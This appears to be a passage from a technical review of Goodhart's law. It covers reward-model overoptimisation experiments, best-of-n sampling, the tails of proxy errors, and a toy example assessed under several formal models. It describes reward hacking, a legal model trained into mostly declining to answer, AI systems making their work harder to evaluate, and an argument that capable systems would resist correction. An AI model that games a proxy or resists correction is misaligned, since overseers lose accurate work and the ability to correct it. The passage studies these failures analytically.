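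Other cases fall outside the feedback models. Fronsdal's overtrained neural network learned from a fixed set of data, which training did not change. A coach who picks players by a noisy test may have the same players to choose from whether he tests them or not. The causal version covers some cases that don't involve measuring people, such as the barometer, but only if someone changes the proxy by some means other than changing the goal.

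One possible single definition is that Goodhart's law applies whenever the average goal value at a given proxy value differs between the old policy and the new one. This covers the borrowers and the barometer, but it also covers McLeay and Tenreyro's successful central bank. It excludes selection with a heavy-tailed error, where the average goal value at each proxy value stays the same and the optimiser has only moved to proxy values that indicate little about the goal.

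Mateusz unifies the cases differently, by treating every Goodhart failure as a mistaken belief about the causal diagram. On this view, an intervention never changes a complete causal diagram, and only seems to when the diagram omits something, such as the borrowers' incentives. The typology still distinguishes mistakes about causes, such as overlooking those incentives, from mistakes only about probabilities, such as a coach misjudging the size of random errors.

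It seems better to use one definition for the damage, such as net harm compared with a stated baseline, and separate models for how it comes about, because those models call for different evidence. Suppose the dean has records of 10,000 departments that were never paid by the paper. If the danger is that very high counts are mostly luck or error, she can find evidence of it in the records of the departments with the highest counts. If the danger is that researchers will start splitting their studies, she can't learn this from the records and has to try the scheme on a few departments first. Even then, researchers who expect the trial to end next year may rush out everything they have, as firms hurry to use a temporary tax credit, so a permanent scheme could have quite different effects.

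## Checking the models against experiments

An experiment can check whether a model's assumptions hold, whether the curve it predicts appears, and whether the remedy it recommends works. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a proxy's error has a heavy tail, performance on the goal should rise and then fall as optimization pressure grows, and stopping early should help. But a proxy that leaves out something important can produce the same curve, and stopping early also helps in that case. To tell the two models apart, an experimenter has to study the proxy's error directly.

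### The gold-model experiments

In the best-known experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far one can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* model, in place of human judges. Its score is the goal G. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. A smaller model's score is the proxy M.

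They optimised each proxy in two ways. In reinforcement learning, they trained a language model to write answers with high proxy scores. In *best-of-n sampling*, they left the model unchanged, had it write n answers to each question, and kept the one with the highest proxy score.

They measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original distribution of answers. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With G set to zero at the start, these formulas fitted the results:

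- best-of-n: G = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β ln d)

Here α mainly describes the initial gains and β the later losses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where G is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the height of the peak, but it is the location.) The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where G is βd. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula gives these results:

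| Answers per question (n) | KL divergence | d | Goal (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

Gao and his colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. But the formulas only describe the curves and don't follow from any mechanism. The one for reinforcement learning is probably wrong near the start, where its slope is infinite.

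Larger reward models did better. The coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters, so the team could predict the gold score's peak for different sizes. In reinforcement learning, a single α worked for all sizes and only β changed, so a larger reward model mainly reduced the later losses. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

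The fall in the gold score rules out the simple model in which the goal and an independent error are both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation leads to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, but they didn't test this explanation separately. A heavy-tailed independent error could also produce a fall. Such an error would bring G back towards zero, whereas the fitted formula eventually goes below zero. In the invented example, the formula reaches zero only at 200 billion answers per question, so best-of-n sampling could hardly distinguish the two explanations.

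KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing optimisation pressure between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence to reach the same gold score, and more to overoptimise. The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead. A theorem about divergence therefore doesn't establish how much training is safe.

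*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and found the same curve. But an imperfect proxy need not produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score is wrong about every answer but still ranks them all correctly.

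### Why best-of-n matches the threshold models

Best-of-n sampling works like selection in the threshold models, except that the threshold is random. The threshold is the second-highest proxy score among the n answers, and the winner is a random draw from the language model's possible answers that score above it. With n = 99, these are the top 2% of possible answers on average.

Results that hold at every threshold therefore also hold for best-of-n. In particular, if the error is independent of the goal, best-of-n can't do worse on average than a random answer, however heavy the error's tail.

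Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe best-of-n by the percentile of the winning answer. If Q(u) is the average goal value of answers at percentile u of the proxy, written as a fraction, the winner's average goal value is

∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

At n = 64, half the winners come from roughly the top 1% of answers. Gui and colleagues prove that the goal can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere. When the goal has an upper limit and the error is independent, their results for normal, exponential and heavy-tailed errors match those of the threshold models.

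Their simulations, which went up to n = 512, confirmed these results but also showed the limits of such tests. With the four heaviest-tailed errors, the goal fell at every correlation strength tested. With a fifth, whose tail was only slightly heavy, it didn't fall, although in theory it eventually must. A flaw confined to the top one in a million answers is practically invisible until n approaches a million, so a curve that is still rising at n = 32 could be falling by n = 1,000.

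### The gold model is also a proxy

Gao and his colleagues acknowledged that a gold model can be wrong about what people want. They also warned that reward models tend to resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxy share a weakness, optimisation can exploit it without lowering the gold score.

One of their own examples shows how a gold score can rise while the answers get worse. The language model had to answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, which got a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and got −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. It got 0.55, though most people would rate the sponge higher. A single riddle is weak evidence about averages over many questions.

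Despite this objection, the experiments show that optimising an imperfect copy of a definite goal, the gold score, can backfire. They are less informative about human judgement. If the gap between gold scores and human judgement widens as optimisation increases, the answers people like best come before the gold score peaks.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran into this problem with creative writing. Their gold model learned from votes for stories on Reddit, and agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it had not seen. Smaller judges learned from the gold model, and language models then learned to write stories that the smaller judges preferred. The gold model rated these stories in Elo points, a scale based on pairwise contests. With one judge, the rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501.

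They also compared judges that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories, but the direct judges produced the better writer in seven of eight comparisons, according to the gold model. When the researchers had a different model compare stories from two of the eight settings, it chose the direct judges' writers in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a direct judge's writer opened with the same line. A gold model that compares two stories at a time can't detect that hundreds of others begin the same way.

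In a separate test, they varied the penalty for departing from the original language model. The gold rating peaked at 357 with the strongest penalty and at 1,122 with the weakest. Within that range, the penalty mostly prevented improvement, so a remedy for overoptimisation can do harm where there is little overoptimisation to prevent.

### How much data a proxy needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a curve from theory before testing it. They assume that the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a policy's KL divergence from an uninformed policy is at most K, then for every positive number t

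gain in G ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, so the gain is at most σ√(2K). For best-of-1,000 sampling, K is 5.9 and the limit is 3.4σ. A judge who could always identify the best of 1,000 answers would gain 3.2σ, so the limit is nearly attainable. The limit also explains why gold scores at first rise roughly in proportion to d.

The amount of preference data sets a second limit, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence should grow only as fast as the logarithm itself, because optimising further risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

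They tested the second limit with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 questions, they generated 8,192 answers and found the n with the highest average gold score. The peak followed the predicted curve with a fit of 97–99% for clean labels and about 95–96% for noisy ones, but with the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. Either way, extra data help slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%.

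The assumption behind the curve, that gold scores follow a normal distribution, was not quite true. On all four questions that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores were skewed towards low values. The curve appeared anyway, so a matching curve can't confirm the assumption used to derive it.

### Tests with checkable answers

Researchers can avoid the gold-model objection by using tasks where they can check whether an answer is correct. Gui and colleagues did this with 13 reward models and five public sets of tasks, using 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task set, the answers in the top eighth by reward score were correct less often than average. All six involved programming tasks.

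With one of these reward models, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 32. With three others, choosing the highest-scoring of several programs was worse than taking the first one. By n = 32, correctness was about 17 points lower with two of them, and 8 points lower with Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of the three.

These three cases test the assumption of independent error as well as the curve. The error here must depend on whether the program is correct, because an independent error can't make best-of-n worse than a random answer. Rescaling the reward scores wouldn't change this, because best-of-n uses only their order. The results fit a model in which the reward model's errors vary more for incorrect programs than for correct ones. Gui and colleagues show that in such a model even normally distributed errors can make the result worse than a random pick.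 Another possible explanation is that the reward models give higher scores to some feature that is common in incorrect programs, and the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Gui and colleagues also tested capping n as a remedy. They chose the cap using half of the data and checked it on the other half. Compared with always using n = 32, the cap raised correctness by 9 percentage points in the six bad combinations and by 0.9 points over all 65. This method requires some correct labels, but far fewer assumptions than a theorem about tails.

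### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. They scored the goal as 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Over 476 training steps, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the goal score and its correlation with the proxy stayed near zero, so by this measure the two decoupled without a reversal.

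A test on 320 separate questions shows what happened to the answers. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 160 | 23 |
| Wrong | 128 | 12 |
| No answer | 32 | 285 |

The average goal value fell from 0.10 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. Someone who cares about accuracy would call this net harm. But if a wrong answer does at least 1.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the trained model is better because it makes so few mistakes. Whether training did net harm therefore depends on how the modeller scores silence.

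The experiment fits the models with omitted features quite well. The program could write at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, and its instructions were to put "yes" or "no" at the end. Writing more therefore left less room for the final answer, and only length earned a reward. By the end of training, its responses reached the limit. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the program learned to avoid answering or ran out of space, and they haven't repeated the test with a higher limit. They also trained only one program, with one random seed.

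It is less clear that this is a case of Goodhart's law in Strathern's sense, which requires the measure to be good before it becomes a target. In a small sample from before training, answers that looked more lawyerly were slightly less likely to be correct, so the proxy may never have been a good measure of correctness.

### How heavy are the tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. In one, the scores of 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal. In the other, Starling 7B, the scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model also looked roughly normal, but the results for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for texts that Starling would score extremely highly. If a language model produced the best text they found 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of over 13. A heavy-tailed reward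 should let a model exploit it with much less KL divergence, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also says that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Its experiments therefore add heavy tails artificially, which shows what such tails would do but not whether they occur. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate tails separately for each prompt. But they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum, so their estimates aren't evidence for or against the theorems about rare, enormous errors.

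All of these measurements are of the proxy score, not the error. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, since a large error could cancel a low goal value. For tasks with checkable answers, Gui and colleagues suggest a more direct test that looks only at the scores of incorrect answers. Incorrect answers all have the same goal value, so differences between their scores are differences in the error.

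| Assumption | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Proxy scores have light tails | Mostly supported, for a few open reward models on ordinary text |
| The error has a light tail | Inferred from proxy scores |
| The error is independent of the goal | False for at least three reward models on programming tasks |
| Goal values are normally distributed | Only roughly true of one gold model's scores |
| Gold models still match human judgement after optimisation | Untested in these experiments |

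Light tails make the fall in Gao's experiment harder to explain, unless the error depends on the goal. Kwa and colleagues think that it does, and that answers with large errors also tend to be worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too.

### From tail theorems to a limit on AI

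*Take Goodhart Seriously*, by Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David, uses the tail theorems to argue for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. Training never achieves its objective perfectly, and the objective never fully expresses what the developers want, so there is always some error. The paper argues that this error plausibly has a heavier tail than the goal, which is the bad case in those theorems, and that nobody can know in advance the point at which optimisation breaks down. It also argues that capable systems would tend to resist correction, which could make the damage irreversible. It concludes that developers need to stop optimising early or restrict the capacity of their models.

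The first step is sound, but the existence of an error doesn't imply that its tail is heavy. The paper predicts a heavy tail because the error can grow along the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. But the number of dimensions doesn't determine the tail. The sum of many independent errors of similar, limited size has a nearly normal distribution, so its tail is light. A heavy tail requires that rare errors can be enormous, and the paper includes no measurement showing that they can.

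The paper's claim that no such measurement is possible, because the goal can't be written as a formula, is too strong. People can judge a sample of answers without being able to write down their standards, and the programming experiments measured how reward models fail without any formula for a good program. But existing measurements don't settle the matter, because they cover single answers to ordinary prompts. The paper applies the theorems to the possible results of training a whole AI system, and the tails there could be quite different.

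The paper's argument about the breaking point is stronger. A rare flaw doesn't show up until the search is strong enough to find it, so success so far doesn't guarantee that further optimisation is safe. This supports a narrower rule, that developers shouldn't optimise much further than they have checked the results. A general limit is harder to justify, because developers who can't locate the breaking point can't tell whether the limit is low enough. With three of the reward models for programming, any n above 1 was already too high.

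## One example assessed under four formal models

Four of the models treat the goal and proxy values of each option as fixed, but they can give different results for the same facts. Neth's world of happiness and beauty is small enough that all four can be applied to it by hand.

### The example

As before, the goal is happiness plus beauty (G = x + y), the proxy is happiness alone (M = x), and neither amount can be negative. Producing x units of happiness takes 2^x units of resources, producing y units of beauty takes 2^y, and 20 units of resources are available in total.

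Since 2^x × 2^y = 2^(x+y), the goal is highest when the product of the two resource amounts is highest. That happens when each gets 10 units, so x and y are both log₂ 10, or about 3.32, and G is about 6.64. The proxy is highest when beauty gets as little as possible, which is 1 unit because 2⁰ = 1. Happiness then gets 19 units, so x and G are both log₂ 19, or about 4.25.

Maximising x therefore lowers the goal's value by 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and raises it by 0.25 when starting from (2, 2). It lowers the value whenever the starting state has a value above 4.25, as about 42% of the feasible states by area do.

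A different proxy that rises with both features could not do more damage. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves that such a proxy can lower the goal's value to a given level only if some Pareto-optimal state is worth that little. Here the Pareto-optimal states are worth between 4.25 and 6.64, so ignoring beauty completely is the worst case.

### Selection from a random draw

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw options at random and discard those with a low proxy value. Suppose every feasible state is equally likely. If x equals t, then y can be anything from 0 to log₂(20 − 2^t), and on average it is half of that maximum:

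E[G | x = t] = t + ½ log₂(20 − 2^t)

This average rises until t is about 3.74 (2^t = 13.3) and then falls. The last two columns of the table show the results of keeping every state whose proxy value is at least t.

| t | Average goal at x = t | Share of states with x ≥ t | Average goal among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.12 | 100% | 3.81 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 46% | 4.68 |
| 3 | 4.79 | 22% | 4.99 |
| 3.44 | 5.04 | 12% | 5.04 |
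| 3.74 | 5.11 | 6% | 5.00 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 2% | 4.84 |
| 4.2 | 4.55 | 0.1% | 4.46 |
| 4.25 (maximum) | 4.25 | one state | 4.25 |

Selection raises the average goal until about 12% of the states remain, and then lowers it. The average still ends above the overall average of 3.81, so this model shows reversal and shortfall but no net harm.

The name for this result depends on the paper. The correlation between x and the goal is 0.63 over all states, but it approaches −0.46 as the share of surviving states shrinks to zero. Near the corner, a small loss of happiness frees enough resources for a gain in beauty about 19 times as large, so survivors with slightly less happiness tend to score higher on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call this a "strong" Goodhart's law because the correlation is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi would call it "weak" because the goal stays below its maximum of 6.64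 but doesn't fall to its minimum of 0.

The error here, M − G = −y, has a correlation of −0.63 with the goal, so the lack of net harm can't be explained by the theorem that selection with an independent error never does worse than a random pick. Whether there is net harm depends on what "equally likely" means. Suppose every way of allocating the resources is equally likely, instead of every combination of x and y. States that use more resources then come up more often, and the average goal of a random state rises from 3.81 to 4.98. Maximising x still leads to 4.25, which is now a net harm because it is below the average, although the world, the goal and the proxy are the same as before.

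### Omitted features

The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell correctly predicts that maximising x drives beauty to zero. Neth's two conditions then determine how bad this is.

Minimal Balance holds because the best state contains 3.32 units of beauty, so maximising x leads to a shortfall of 2.40.

Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the status quo. A state without beauty is worth at most 4.25. At (3, 3) the condition holds because 4.25 is less than 6. Maximising x then does net harm. At (2, 2) it fails because the state with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty is better than the status quo.

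With only one counted and one omitted feature, this failure also means that no harm occurs, unlike in the recommender example.

### Hackability

Skalse and colleagues defined hackability for policies, but the same definition works for states. A move from (3, 3) to (3.1, 2.8) raises x by 0.1 and lowers the goal by 0.1, so x and the goal are a hackable pair. The definition doesn't depend on a starting point, so the pair is still hackable for someone at (2, 2), even though maximising x is an improvement for them.

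The proxy x + 0.99y is hackable, like the one that slightly undervalued the kitchen, but maximising it leads to a state whose value is within 0.0001 of the best. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the general objection that we can't tell from a proxy's hackability whether optimising it produces a beneficial or harmful policy.

If we apply the definition to only two states, the start and the end, it becomes a simple test for net harm.

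### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward and getting less true reward than the base policy does. In this example, the base policy picks states at random.

If it picks evenly from all feasible combinations of x and y, the correlation is 0.63 and the average goal is 3.81. Maximising x gives a goal of 4.25, so no reward hacking occurs. If it instead picks x and y independently and evenly between 2.7 and 3.3, the correlation is 0.71 and the average goal is 6, so maximising x is reward hacking. Moving the centre of this square from (3, 3) to (2, 2) leaves the correlation at 0.71 but lowers the average goal to 4, so maximising x is no longer reward hacking.

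A designer who sees a correlation of 0.71 therefore can't tell which case she is in. That depends on how good the base policy already is.

The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved is conservative here. Under the first base policy, keeping the half of the states with the most happiness gives an average goal of 4.62, while the guarantee ensures only that it is at least 4.0. Keeping only the top 12% gives the highest average goal, but the guarantee no longer ensures any improvement.

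### Why the verdicts differ

| Model | Compared with | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, all states equally likely | Average state (3.81) | Reversal, no net harm | Reversal, no net harm |
| Selection, all allocations equally likely | Average state (4.98) | Net harm | Net harm |
| Minimal Balance | Best state (6.64) | Shortfall | Shortfall |
| Actual Balance | Starting state (6 or 4) | Net harm | No net harm |
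| Hackability | Nothing | Hackable | Hackable |
| Correlated proxy, all states equally likely | Average state (3.81) | No hacking | No hacking |
| Correlated proxy, states near the start | Average near the start (6 or 4) | Hacking | No hacking |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Except for hackability, which doesn't depend on where optimisation ends, every test in the table compares the same final state, worth 4.25, with a baseline. That value is above the baselines of 3.81 and 4 but below those of 4.98, 6 and 6.64. The selection model averages over good and bad starting states. If all states are equally likely, maximising x raises the goal by 0.44 on average, although it lowers the goal from 42% of them. Marklund and colleagues, who also present their theorem as a formalisation of Goodhart's law, use another baseline, the best that an uninformed policy can achieve.

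The two balance conditions differ at (2, 2) because they test for different outcomes. Maximising x from there is both an improvement and a missed opportunity, so both verdicts are correct.

Reversal depends partly on the *optimisation process*. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes how Khalaf and colleagues distinguish several shapes the goal's curve can take as pressure on the proxy rises. Along four paths in Neth's world, the curve takes different shapes even though the goal and proxy are the same. Happiness rises throughout all four.

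| Start | Path to (4.25, 0) | Goal along the way |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | Use spare resources for happiness, then take them from beauty | Rises from 6 to 6.58, then falls to 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | Straight line | Falls steadily from 6 to 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | Straight line | Rises steadily from 4 to 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | Straight to (2.5, 0), then add happiness | Falls from 4 to 2.5, then rises to 4.25 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow any of these paths, so a reversal doesn't follow from their theorem. Karwowski and colleagues assume steepest ascent, which takes the first path from (3, 3). On that path, the goal falls below 6 only after x passes 4, when the proxy is at 94% of its maximum. From (2, 2), steepest ascent first raises x to 4, where the goal is 6, and then reduces beauty.

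Their measure of reversal, the normalised drop height, is 0.35 from (3, 3) and 0.26 from (2, 2), so it shows a considerable drop even for the person who ends up better off than she started. Their stopping rule works well here. The angle between goal and proxy is 45°, so the rule stops once x rises at less than 71% of its maximum rate. On both paths this happens as soon as the spare resources run out, when the goal is 6.58 on one path and 6 on the other.

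### When people respond to the measure

So far, each state has had one proxy value, whether or not anyone used the proxy as a target. Suppose instead that regional officials report how happy people are, and gain one point for every point of happiness they report. As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, they can exaggerate, but they lose something by doing so. Exaggerating by a points takes effort that would have been useful elsewhere, and lowers the goal by a²/2 points. An official's net gain from exaggerating, a − a²/2, is largest when a is 1, so everyone exaggerates by one point and the goal falls by half a point.

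A region that stays at (3, 3) now reports 4 instead of 3 and is worth 5.5 instead of 6. The measure has risen and the goal has fallen, although neither happiness nor beauty has changed. A region that maximises happiness ends up worth 3.75 instead of 4.25, below both the starting value of 4 at (2, 2) and the average state's 3.81. Every verdict of "no net harm" or "no hacking" in the table is therefore wrong once people respond.

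The problem is clearer with a perfect proxy. Suppose the government rewards reported happiness and reported beauty equally, so that M = G for every honest report. This proxy is acceptable under all four models because it has no error, omits no feature, is unhackable, and has a correlation of 1 with the goal. But officials now exaggerate both numbers, and each exaggeration takes half a point off the result. The best attainable result is 6.64 − 1 = 5.64, so a region that starts at (3, 3) still ends up worse off overall.

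As with the loan applicants, subtracting the exaggeration doesn't recover the wasted effort, and hidden differences between regions make the correction unreliable. Suppose exaggeration is impossible in a region at (3, 3) but takes half as much effort as before in a region at (2, 2). The first region reports 3 points of happiness and is worth 6. The second exaggerates by 2, reports 4, and is worth 3. Honest reports would rank the two regions correctly.

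Wang and Huang draw a similar distinction for AI systems. In what they call the Goodhart regime, a system shifts effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation covers, and wider coverage helps. In the Campbell regime, the system also makes its work harder to evaluate accurately. Their claims about the Campbell regime are conjectures, but the distinction matters in the example, where measuring beauty as well as happiness keeps beauty from being neglected and also adds a second number to exaggerate.

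A modeller could add exaggeration to the description of each state and apply the four models again. She would first have to know that people can exaggerate and what they lose by it. She couldn't learn this from records made before the target was set, because they contain only honest reports. She would also have to adapt the omitted-features model, because the proxy falls as honesty rises rather than staying the same. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi treat causality separately in *On the strength of goodhart's law*. They distinguish three causal structures, including a confounding factor, in which using a model that leaves out the structure can make the proxy diverge from the goal.

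### A checklist for a new formalisation

1. *Write down the baseline as a number, then try another.* The same final value of 4.25 is a gain for someone at (2, 2) and a loss for someone at (3, 3).
2. *Describe the options in different units.* Drawing allocations of resources instead of amounts of happiness and beauty turned "no net harm" into "net harm".
3. *Specify how the optimiser moves.* Without a path, nobody can say whether the goal will rise before it falls.
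4. *Try a nearly perfect proxy.* Hackability gives x + 0.99y the same verdict as x, although one leads almost to the best state and the other misses it by 2.40.
5. *Check a theorem's assumptions before using it to explain a result.* The theorem about independent errors seemed to explain why selection did no net harm, but the error was not independent.
6. *Look up what the labels mean.* "Strong" in one paper and "weak" in another describe the same result here.
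7. *Don't read a missing guarantee as a prediction of failure.* The guarantee for correlated proxies gives out at the top 12% of states, where selection works best.
8. *Ask what happens if people respond, even when the proxy equals the goal.* All four models approve of measuring happiness and beauty together, but exaggerated reports still leave a region that starts at (3, 3) worse off.
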